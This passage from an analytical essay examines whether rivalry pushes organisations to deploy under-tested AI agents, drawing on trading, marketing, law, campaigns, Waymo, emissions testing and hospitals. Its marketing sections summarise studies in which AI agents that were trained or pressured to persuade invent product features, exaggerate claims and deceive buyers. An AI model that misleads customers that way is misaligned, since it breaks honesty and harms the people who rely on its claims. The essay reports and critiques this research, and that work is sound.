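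But Robinhood has other reasons to offer agents, such as the extra trading they may bring. It also offered agents to more technical users for four months before opening them to everyone, and at first let the agents trade only shares. There appear to be no public figures on how often the agents fail, so outsiders can't tell whether four months was enough.

### What professional firms use

Large financial firms seem more cautious about letting AI make decisions. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms said they used AI, but only 2% of their reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, reported in 2025 that firms used AI for tasks such as automated trading, investment research and advice. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reported in December 2025 that its members most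 often used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. Agents have improved a lot since these reports, and firms may now give them more freedom.

A trader at the trading firm Optiver gave language models the exam that the firm's interns take, then a mock assessment meant for traders with six months' experience, according to Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*. This is one firm's account of its own work. Firms with profitable agents have good reason to keep them secret, so public evidence may make the industry look more cautious than it is.

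### Whose money is at risk

A firm that trades its own money has a strong reason to be careful, like the user in the earlier example who earns by the point. Knight lost far more from the faulty trades than from the $12 million settlement the SEC (2013) announced, which was less than 3% of the trading loss.

This discipline weakens when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of making $20 million and a 10% chance of losing $300 million. The table shows the average result for each of three people who might decide whether to use it.

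| Who decides | Average result for them |
|---|---|
| An owner who can cover the whole loss | −$12 million |
| An owner who can lose at most $100 million | +$8 million |
| A manager who gets 20% of any profit and bears none of the loss | +$3.6 million |

The second owner gains on average because the firm's lenders and trading partners bear the other $200 million of losses from a failure. The manager gains even though the investors lose, unless the manager would also lose their job or reputation after a failure. A manager whose pay depends on rank may have another reason to gamble when behind, although the evidence from real funds is mixed.

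Firms also notice some trading failures much faster than others. Knight knew within minutes that something was wrong. But suppose an agent's choices trail the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points from year to year. The firm would need about 60 years of results to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the agent was doing worse than the market. A firm can lose money on such an agent for a long time and blame bad luck.

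### Costs to other traders

Much of what a firm loses through a trading error goes to whoever it traded with. But errors also move prices, which affects people who never dealt with the firm. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks during the 45 minutes, and the price of each moved by more than 10%. Some investors got better prices as a result and others got worse ones. Knight didn't have to consider either group when it decided how carefully to check its servers.

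The flash crash of May 6, 2010 affected far more people. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that a fund company had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures in a market that was already falling. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster still. Share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes, but exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. CME Group, which ran the futures market, disputed that the sale had caused the crash.

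The crash shows how a program can follow its instructions and still do damage when it interacts with other programs. It doesn't show that competition leads to poor testing, because the fund company wanted to protect itself against falling prices and wasn't racing a rival. Budish, Cramton and Shim told US regulators that grouping orders into frequent auctions would probably make small flash crashes less likely, partly because continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

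AI agents could cause a similar problem if many of them respond to the same news in the same way. Robinhood's customers choose from only a few models, and Roberts says agents might move into or out of an investment together. Customers who each tested only their own agent would miss this danger.

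## Does the fight for customers reward unreliable marketing agents?

Sellers who train an AI model to win customers can make it less truthful without meaning to. There is much less evidence that they knowingly use unreliable agents for fear that a rival might get ahead. The pressure from rivals depends partly on whether advertising takes customers from competitors or brings new customers into the market. Economists have measured this unusually well for cigarettes and antidepressants.

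### Cigarettes and antidepressants

US cigarette makers once spent heavily on television and radio commercials, which seem mostly to have moved smokers from one brand to another. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand but made the companies compete harder before 1971. A company that stopped advertising alone would probably have lost smokers to the others. In 1969 the industry offered to take all its commercials off the air at the same time if Congress exempted it from antitrust law, according to *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron). Congress banned the commercials starting in January 1971.

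The industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and cigarette sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year over the next five years. But the ban also removed the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had carried for free to balance the commercials, so Doron's sales figures don't isolate the effect of cigarette advertising.

Economists disagree about how much the companies gained. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition and raised profits. Iwasaki and Tremblay (2009), in *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*, also concluded that the companies benefited, because they could make the same sales with less advertising. But Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, found no sign of a benefit in tobacco companies' share prices. The savings may also have been brief. Qi (2011),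 in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, reports that advertising spending exceeded its old level within five years, whereas Doron reports that it stayed lower. Cigarette advertising is also not purely zero-sum, since *Tobacco Advertising*, which examines evidence from several countries, concludes that comprehensive bans can reduce smoking, although partial bans do little.

Antidepressant commercials enlarge the market. A viewer who recognises the symptoms in a commercial still has to see a doctor, who may prescribe a competitor's drug. Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, compared US households that lived close together but saw different commercials because a television-market border ran between them. A company's commercials raised its own sales and, to a lesser extent, its rivals'. Shapiro (2022) later estimated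 that 10% more advertising led to 0.3% more new prescriptions.

Antidepressant makers have a reason to let their rivals do the advertising, and Shapiro found that they advertised less where rivals advertised more. In his simulations, a cooperative that set advertising for the whole industry would buy four times as much advertising, enlarging the market by 18% and raising profits by 14%. He treats these figures as upper limits. If a rival deployed a good marketing agent, a cigarette maker would have had to respond, but an antidepressant maker could wait and pick up some of the new patients the agent attracted.

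### Why most sellers shouldn't gamble

Even when advertising only moves customers between rival shops, a shop that loses twelve customers is worse off than one that loses a single customer, whereas a candidate who loses badly is no worse off than one who loses narrowly. The shop should therefore decline any agent that loses it customers on average, like the user in the earlier example who earns by the point.

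Rivalry can still lead two shops to deploy an agent that benefits neither, as with the two tied campaigns. If the agent wins customers only from the other shop, the gains cancel out once both deploy it, but both still pay its fees.

Some people in marketing have a reason to gamble on an unreliable agent. A sales manager who will be fired for missing a quarterly target has little more to lose by missing it badly. Two agencies competing for one large contract are in much the same position as two candidates, and so is a start-up that will close unless it doubles its customers by spring.

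### How El and Zou trained models to persuade

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how training a model to win over an audience affects its honesty. The study used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

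The audience was a third model, GPT-4o mini, which played 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback adds training to predict what each person thought of the two messages.

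To check honesty, El and Zou had the larger model GPT-4o compare each message with its source three times, then averaged the results. GPT-4o's verdict matched a human's in 88 of 100 sampled messages. The pitches for a watch case are an example of the kind of error the check was meant to catch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it mentioned soft silicone, which appears nowhere in the product description.

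### What the percentages mean

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains and harms are measured on different scales. The 6.3% gain means the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a tie. The 14.0% rise is relative, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

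The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. In the sales pair, the 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama after text feedback. The two election figures come from different models. The table matches each gain with the change in false content for the same model and training method.

| Task | Model and training | Wins against untrained model | Messages with false content, before and after | Relative change |
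|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
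| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The social media result for Qwen is large and hardly varied between the three checks. The 14.0% result for sales is much weaker. In two of the three checks, GPT-4o flagged 26 of Llama's 1,024 pitches (2.54%) both before and after training. Nearly all of the difference comes from the third check, where it flagged only 18 before training.

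False content and success didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. With these measures included, misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

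El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographics such as age, sex and income. Training again made the models more persuasive. On average, misleading sales pitches rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change. Social media disinformation rose by 9%, compared with 71% in the first experiment. The evidence for the gains in persuasiveness is therefore stronger than the evidence for the harms.

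In one test, real people read pairs of product descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. But nobody spent any money, and a real customer who receives a case that isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. The test also doesn't show that false claims won people over, and the political chatbots described earlier became no more persuasive when researchers told them to make things up.

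### Less truthful agents and more tolerant users

El and Zou measured how training changes a model. The argument about relative stakes is about how many failures a user will accept, and nobody in the experiment decided whether to use an unreliable agent. Both effects could occur in the same company if it picks the agent that sells most and doesn't check what the agent tells customers.

A seller doesn't have to like risk to accept the trained model. Suppose two shops each show a pitch to the same 1,000 customers, and one shop switches to the Llama model trained with text feedback. If El and Zou's averages hold, that shop would make about 559 of the sales instead of 500 and show 26 misleading pitches instead of 23. It gains from the switch unless each extra misleading pitch hurts it as much as losing 18 sales. If the other shop switches too, each goes back to 500 sales, and customers see about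 52 misleading pitches in total instead of 46.

The experiment doesn't establish that rivalry causes the dishonesty, either. Training compared each model's messages only with other messages by the same model. A company with no competitors could train its agent on customers' reactions in the same way, and might get the same result.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to testing rivalry, because it put simulated sellers under three kinds of pressure: higher platform fees, heavy debt and a price war. When only a seller's reputation discouraged lying, the agents deceived buyers about equally often under all three. Adding a warranty system nearly eliminated deception under the fees and the debt, but in the price war deception stayed about as common as it was without warranties.

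### Agents that sell to other agents

Agents can exaggerate without any special training. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents rewrote the descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents chose between the tools from the descriptions alone. The sellers' instructions were neutral, but every seller model added claims about information that its tool provided less than half the time. A directory that advertised phone numbers but had them for only a third of its entries would be making this kind of claim. Given the same instructions and incentives, some models went about ten times as far beyond their evidence as others. A company's choice of model may therefore matter more than how fierce its competition is.

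Exaggeration doesn't always help an agent win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents bid against each other for work. Agents that hadn't learned from earlier bids lied more when they were explicitly allowed to deceive, but they didn't win more often. When the bidding took several turns, one group of models won 66% of the time with permission to deceive and 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception.

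Human marketers have started writing for AI readers too. In The CMO Survey's *Highlights and Insights Report 2026* (2026), a Duke University survey of US marketing leaders, 41.5% of companies said they tried to get their content into AI-generated search results. If an AI answer recommends only three products, the seller with the fourth-best description gains no customers from it. Sellers then have more reason to risk a bold claim than they do in an ordinary advertisement, which can win a few customers without being the best.

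### How much marketers use AI, and what they gain

Companies in The CMO Survey said in January 2026 that they used AI in 24.2% of their marketing activities, up from 13.1% two years earlier, and expected to reach 55.9% within three years. Creating content was the most common use, reported by 73.9% of companies. These figures cover any use of AI and don't separate agents that negotiate with customers from people who ask a chatbot for a slogan.

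Preparation seems to be lagging behind. Training has fallen to 3.8% of marketing spending, from a high of 5.8% before the pandemic. The share of companies that say they continuously test and adjust their digital marketing fell from 67.2% in 2022 to 60.5%. This second fall is weak evidence of haste, because the question covers trying out different advertisements as well as looking for an agent's mistakes, and because a fall of this size could be chance if the 2022 survey had about as many replies as the 2026 one.

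Respondents also reported better sales productivity, happier customers and lower overheads from AI, but they rated their ability to show a return on marketing technology at only 4.4 out of 7. The figures for single industries are especially unreliable because they can rest on very few responses. The American Marketing Association, a sponsor of the survey, highlights a 30% increase in sales productivity in real estate, the largest of any sector, but only about seven of the 308 respondents (2.3%) worked in real estate.

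A measured gain for one seller may not be a gain for sellers as a group. Meta's AI tools raised conversions (purchases or other actions an advertiser wants) by 7% for the advertisers that used them, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy*. If the extra buyers would otherwise have gone to competitors, the gain will shrink as those competitors adopt the same tools, while Meta still collects advertising fees.

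### Do firms adopt AI because of their rivals?

Some executives say competition is pushing companies to adopt AI. One marketing chief told the consultancy BCG that beauty start-ups were using new AI tools "to take share", and another, at an insurance company, described pressure from the board and chief executive to move faster. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has warned that companies must use generative AI to remain competitive. But BCG sells advice on adopting AI and Amazon sells AI services, so both benefit when companies fear being left behind.

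Saving money is at least as plausible a motive. In The CMO Survey, marketing budgets were 9.0% of company revenue, their lowest share in several years. MediaPost's *CMOs Find AI Helps Adapt To Lower Budgets* (2026) reports that when the research firm Gartner asked 401 marketing leaders in early 2026 what had made their departments more cost-efficient, AI was among the top three answers. The question was about costs, though, so respondents had no opportunity to mention rivals.

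Surveys are a poor way to settle this. Only 14.6% of the people Duke contacted replied, and those who are proud of their AI projects may have been more likely to answer. Executives may also name whichever motive sounds best to their board. A better test would compare markets. If rivalry drives adoption, companies should deploy agents sooner, and test them less, in markets where advertising mostly moves customers between brands than in markets where it brings in new customers, as it does for antidepressants. If companies mainly want to cut costs, the type of market should make little difference.

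### The case against Air AI

Some businesses may buy unreliable agents because the seller misleads them. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Air AI, which had advertised "conversational AI" as a replacement for customer service staff. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company also told buyers they could earn large sums with its services. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the complaint describes the technology as "replacing existing or future sales representatives with AI agents".

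The FTC also accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services performed and of offering false refund guarantees. CFO Dive reported that its customers, mostly entrepreneurs and small businesses, allegedly lost about $19 million. If the allegations are right, these buyers thought the services worked when they paid for them, so they hadn't weighed a high failure rate against the threat from a competitor.

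Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) reports that the settlement bans the company from marketing business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, most of which the FTC will suspend because the company and its operators can't pay it. Like the trading firm that can lose at most $100 million, a seller with little money can lose only what it has, so it can make promises about its agent that would ruin a richer seller.

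## Do deployment standards fall when stakes are relative?

If the earlier model is right, an organisation that gains only by beating a rival should test an AI agent less than a similar organisation paid by results, unless it is well ahead. Nobody appears to have measured this directly. In other industries, competition has lowered standards in some cases and raised them in others. Which happens seems to depend on whether the people choosing between competitors can see quality and want it.

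### Predictions that could prove false

Researchers could measure a deployment standard by the number of trial runs, the share of outputs a person reviews, or the number of known faults remaining at launch. The table lists the model's predictions and the result that would count against each.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Contestants who are tied or behind test less than similar organisations paid by results | They test as much or more |
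| Clear favourites test more than similar organisations paid by results | They test as little as other contestants |
| A fixed end date cuts testing more when there is a rival | Organisations with the same deadline and no rival cut testing just as much |
| Rivalry cuts testing most where failures are hard to see | It cuts testing equally where failures show at once |
| Rivalry cuts testing most where outsiders bear the cost | It cuts testing equally where the user bears the cost |

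People are tempted to test less when they face a deadline, when failures are hidden, or when others would bear the harm, even if they have no rival. The party that ran the Iowa caucuses had no opponent, and its app still failed. To show that competition lowers standards, a researcher would have to show that people test less with a rival than without one under the same conditions.

The predictions about underdogs and favourites apply only when a single failure could decide the contest, not when an agent makes many small, independent mistakes.

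### The four cases

There is little evidence on actual standards. In May 2026 the newsletter Anchor Change surveyed 68 campaign professionals. A third had no AI policy, although 75% named inaccurate or misleading output as their biggest concern. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am. In that survey, 43% said their firm had no AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said it had a written policy that it actively enforced. Policies are only a rough guide to testing, because a lawyer without one may still check every citation, and staff at Sullivan & Cromwell didn't follow the policies they had.

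| Case | Prize rule | Who bears a failure | How fast it shows | Who looks for it | Predicted standard | Observed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texting agents | One winner | Candidate and misled voters | Perhaps never, because chats are private | Opponents and reporters, with little access | Lowest, except for clear favourites | No published failure rates, and many campaigns without an AI policy |
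| AI-written court filings | One winner, or a settlement | Lawyer, client, opponent and court | Days for an invented case, longer for a weak argument | Opponent and judge | Fairly high | Few enforced policies, and over 2,300 court decisions about hallucinations |
| Trading agents | Money earned, or rank for some managers | Owners, or clients and lenders | Minutes for runaway orders, decades for poor choices | The firm and regulators | High with the firm's own money, lower with clients' | Large firms seldom let AI decide alone in 2024; Robinhood's customers now can |
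| Marketing agents | Payment for each customer | Seller and misled customers | Days if customers complain, otherwise never | Customers and regulators | Close to that of a seller without rivals | No good measure |

Court filings look worst in the last column, although the model predicts a fairly high standard for them, which may be evidence against the model. But opponents and judges search filings for mistakes, and judges publish what they find, whereas a campaign agent that misleads one voter in a hundred may leave no public trace. Counts of known failures therefore depend partly on how hard people look for them. Comparing people within one field avoids some of this problem.

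### Litigators and contract lawyers

British barristers, who argue cases in court, use AI less than lawyers whose work is less adversarial. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that LexisNexis, which sells legal research tools, surveyed 543 UK legal professionals. In companies' own legal departments, 89% used AI at least once a week, compared with 68% in small law firms and just over half of barristers. If relative stakes alone made people quick to adopt AI, barristers should have been among the most frequent users.

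Barristers may use AI less because an opponent and a judge will read whatever they cite, but lower use doesn't prove that they check its output more. According to LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, 87% of respondents from the Bar worried about hallucinations, only slightly more than the 83% of all respondents who did. Company lawyers may also be under more pressure to save money, since they are a cost to their employer.

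In contract work, both sides usually want a contract that works, but a mistake can stay hidden until a dispute years later. Vaquill AI's *What Lawyers Want From Legal AI in 2026* summarises a study of 534 contract lawyers in 75 countries, all of whom already used AI. Of those who mostly used general chatbots, only 7% were very confident in the output. The summary doesn't report how much of that output they checked, and the company behind the study sells a competing tool. Without the same figures for litigators, we can't tell whether rivalry or hidden mistakes matter more.

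Larger law firms report more pressure to adopt AI but account for few of the recorded errors, perhaps because they have the resources to check their filings. In the 8am survey, 39% of all respondents felt no pressure to keep up with competitors' use of AI, compared with 17% of those in firms with more than 20 lawyers. The 17% is imprecise because only about 5% of respondents worked in firms of that size. Small firms and lawyers working alone produced about 90% of the faulty filings that Pfefferkorn analysed.

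Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), which covered more than 700 lawyers, identifies competition as the main reason law firms adopt AI. But firms compete for clients over many years, and a client who learns of an invented citation can leave. Such competition could therefore speed up adoption without making firms check AI output less carefully.

### Campaigns and election offices

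Campaigns and local election offices work towards the same election day, but only campaigns have an opponent, so the deadline can't explain differences in their AI use. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March survey of 213 US political consultants, found that 83% used AI at least weekly, 38% had tried AI agents, and 13% actively used agents at work. In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), which 834 officials answered early in the year, 16% used AI in their work at all, up from 5% in 2024. Those who did mostly used it to draft social media posts and make graphics.

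The gap between consultants and election officials is large, as the rivalry explanation would predict, but there are other reasons for it. Consultants sell their services and often work for private firms that can buy new tools without asking anyone. Election offices are public bodies. Of the officials, 80% said their budgets needed to grow, and 46% wanted government guidance on using AI. Money seems to matter on the campaign side too, since 49% of consultants at firms with more than 25 employees had tried agents, compared with 33% at firms with five or fewer.

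The two parties also differ, although they compete for the same seat. The Democratic National Committee limits which chatbots its staff may use, but those limits may not reflect a stricter standard of reliability. An official told Axios that the committee allows Gemini because it works well with the committee's existing tools, which has little to do with how often Gemini makes mistakes.

These figures don't measure testing. A fairer comparison would take a chatbot that one company sells to both campaigns and election offices, and count how many questions about voting dates and polling places each buyer tried before launch. If the model is right, campaigns in close races should try fewer questions than election offices, and campaigns with a safe lead should try more.

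### Trading desks and settlement teams

After a trade, a bank's settlement team makes sure that the shares and the money change hands. A failed payment costs the bank the same however well other banks' payments go through, so this work has absolute stakes. A trading desk in the same bank may be racing rivals to a price, which makes its stakes relative. The two teams have the same owner and follow many of the same rules, so comparing them would be a good test of whether relative stakes lower the standards for deploying AI agents.

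There appear to be no public figures comparing how trading desks and settlement teams test AI agents. A desk that trades the bank's own money might test more than a settlement team, despite pressure from rivals, because it can lose a fortune in minutes, as Knight Capital did. The model predicts lighter testing mainly where a trader's bonus depends on rank or where clients bear the losses.

### How much teams test when no single rival is in view

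Teams that build agents for ordinary business use often do little formal testing. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 projects in depth, according to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that 75% of the projects had no set of benchmark tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. Only 39% of the practitioners compared their agent with the software or people it would replace.

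*AlphaEval* (2026) reports similar habits at 27 companies that sell AI products. About 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and 26% had no explicit criteria for judging their agents. Some 63% had little confidence that an update to the model would improve their product.

These companies have competitors, but most aren't in a contest that one side wins outright on a fixed day. A campaign that launched an agent without a benchmark would therefore be doing what most teams do, and we would need more evidence to attribute this to pressure from its opponent. Many of the teams also used human oversight to limit the damage an under-tested agent could do. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work, and 68% let it take at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

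### Medical devices and driverless cars

Medical devices and driverless cars are natural comparisons because their users face absolute stakes. A heart patient needs a pacemaker that works, whether or not another brand works better. But the manufacturer has rivals and may want to reach the market first. In the United States, regulators must also clear or approve most moderate- and high-risk devices before they go on sale. Thorough testing of pacemakers therefore doesn't show what manufacturers would do if absolute stakes were their only reason to be careful.

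Waymo's recent trouble on freeways is similarly mixed. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken steps to correct the problem.

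The order covered only California. Waymo chose to stop freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the company's second freeway halt of the year in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The same kind of failure recurred after a correction, so Waymo's testing before it returned to freeways missed something important. Competition for riders and cities may have hurried that return. Construction zones may also vary so much that a longer test would have missed the fault too. The public accounts don't settle this.

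The wider pause could likewise come from concern for safety, fear of similar orders in other states, or a wish to protect the brand. Waymo could pause more easily than a campaign could, because its cars kept working on city streets and it could still return to the freeways the next year. A campaign that withdraws its agent for a month in October can't make up the lost time after the election.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

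New York licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth thousands of dollars. A false pass benefits both the driver and the garage but exposes other people to the car's excess emissions.

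Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the car's age, mileage and model, the area and the year. Since about 7% of cars fail, roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed passes when there is one more station nearby. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

Areas with many garages might have higher pass rates because their cars are better maintained, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition shouldn't matter. City governments, universities and similar bodies owned 442 stations that tested only their own vehicles. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around, did not rise either.

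The rules also made cheating easier on some cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this resets several indicators that recover only after a lot of driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. Each extra neighbouring competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition therefore lowered standards where cheating was easy, and allowing one fewer unset indicator was enough to prevent most of this effect.

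New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Like an underdog, a new station may have little to lose, since 40% closed within a year. But Bennett and colleagues estimate that new stations were more lenient than established ones only with five or more neighbours, which just 6% of stations had. With no neighbours, new stations' pass rate was about one percentage point lower. These estimates qualify the paper's conclusion that new stations lead the race to the bottom.

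### Hospitals that kept more patients alive

In England, competition between hospitals seems to have improved care. From 2006, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and a website showed waiting times. The National Health Service paid a fixed amount for each diagnosis, so hospitals couldn't compete on price. *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (American Economic Association, 2016) reports that patients began to move towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival after heart attacks.

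Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals with different numbers of competitors nearby. The reform gave patients with only one hospital nearby little new choice, so that hospital had less reason to improve. Survival 30 days after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, with no detectable increase in costs. Heart attack survival is a useful measure because ambulance crews usually choose the hospital, so it is harder for a hospital to improve its results by attracting healthier patients.

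A critic writing for the Health Foundation disputes the result, objecting that such studies assume hospital records identify heart attacks reliably and that statistical adjustments remove the differences between patients. The critic thinks competition has a marginal benefit at best.

Prices were fixed for both the garages and the hospitals, so they competed on quality by giving customers more of what they wanted, which was survival for patients and a passing result for drivers. Neither case is zero-sum in the way an election is, because a garage or a hospital gains from each customer and doesn't need to finish first. The two cases offer some evidence about what happens when failures are visible or hidden and about who bears the consequences, but almost none about whether a contestant who is behind tests less.

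### When rivalry rewards reliability

Companies that sell AI agents should compete on reliability if buyers can compare failure rates and are themselves harmed by the failures. Public tests of agent safety, such as Gray Swan's, let buyers make some comparisons. A campaign has a strong reason to avoid an agent that insults voters, since the insult could end up in the news. It has less reason to pay for one that gives the right polling date slightly more often, because a voter who misses the election may never find out why.

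Lawyers say they want reliable tools. Those in the LexisNexis survey ranked data security, transparency about how a product uses AI, and human oversight above cost when choosing a supplier. Contract lawyers in the study that Vaquill AI summarises asked for verification and sources more than any other new feature. But about three-quarters of them mostly used general chatbots, even though users of specialised legal tools were more likely to trust the output, so convenience may still attract more customers than accuracy.

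Competitors who expect to compete again also have more reason to be careful. "No firm wants to be known for using AI badly," Bhavisa Patel of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland told LexisNexis. A loss of reputation works like a penalty outside the contest, and in the earlier model such penalties matter most to underdogs. A political consultant who hopes to work for ten more candidates therefore has more reason to test an agent than a candidate who will run only once.

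Opponents can help keep standards up by publicising an agent's mistakes, as lawyers already do in court. A campaign staff member who receives a text from the other side's agent could question it for an hour and publish its worst answer. A campaign that expects this should ask those questions first. It would probably still miss dull mistakes, such as a wrong closing time for a polling station, because they make poor headlines.

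*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses an economic model to show that a market of many small firms can avoid profitable misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. A company that sold unusually cautious agents to hospitals or banks would be specialising in this sense. The garages couldn't easily do the same, because nearly every driver wants the same result.

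### Which predictions researchers have tested

The emissions study gives the best support for the predictions about hidden failures and harm to outsiders. Competition led to more false passes where mechanics could cheat easily. But every false pass harmed outsiders, so the study can't show whether competition would have done less damage if the harm had fallen on drivers instead. The comparison with hospitals suggests that competition would have done less, though the two industries differ in many other ways.

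Nobody appears to have studied whether a tied or trailing contestant tests an AI agent less than someone paid by results. The closest evidence is Hill and Stein's experiment, in which biologists who expected a rival planned slightly fewer checks, but it didn't vary who was ahead. Whether favourites test more is also untested. Leading weightlifters do choose lighter weights, but choosing a safer lift is different from spending weeks looking for faults in an agent. If someone collected data on testing by campaigns and election offices, comparing the two could show whether having a rival makes a deadline more harmful.

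A study of this kind could be small. In the earlier example, a tied contestant needs 17 clean trials and someone paid by results needs 38. Even if real organisations typically differed from others in their group by a factor of nearly three, comparing about 25 tied campaigns with 25 election offices would detect the gap four times out of five. Getting the testing records would be the difficult part, because they mostly belong to vendors and their clients.

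## Which rules could keep rivals from deploying too early?

A rule that binds both sides of a tied contest can stop them from deploying unreliable agents without changing either side's chance of winning. In the earlier example of two tied contestants, if only one side gives up its agent, its chance of winning falls to 46.1%. If a rule stops both, each keeps its 50% chance and saves the $20,000 its agent costs, and people outside the contest no longer suffer from the agents' failures.

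Each side still has a reason to break the rule. With $1 million at stake, secretly deploying the agent is worth $39,000 to a side, or $19,000 after paying for the agent. To remove the $19,000 gain, the fine must exceed $95,000 if the chance of being caught is 20%, or $380,000 if it is 5%.

A ban also deprives people of an agent's correct answers. The next table compares a ban with a rule that requires both sides to test and repair their agents until the failure rate is 2%. The comparison ignores fees and assumes that the agents fail independently.

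| Rule | Tied contestant's chance of winning | Chance of winning if 6 points behind | Chance that at least one agent fails, tied contest | Same, with a 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9.5% | 19% | 10% |
| Test until the failure rate is 2% | 50% | 8.3% | 4% | 4% |
| Ban | 50% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With a 6-point gap and no rule, only the underdog deploys the agent. Testing makes the agent safe enough that the favourite wants to use it too, which removes some of the advantage the underdog gets from it. Even so, testing hurts the underdog less than half as much as a ban does.

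### Automatic checks on trades

US stock trading has had a rule of this kind since 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as the Market Access Rule, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker must control the checks itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

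Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges without any checks, a practice called naked access. In the SEC's example, a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

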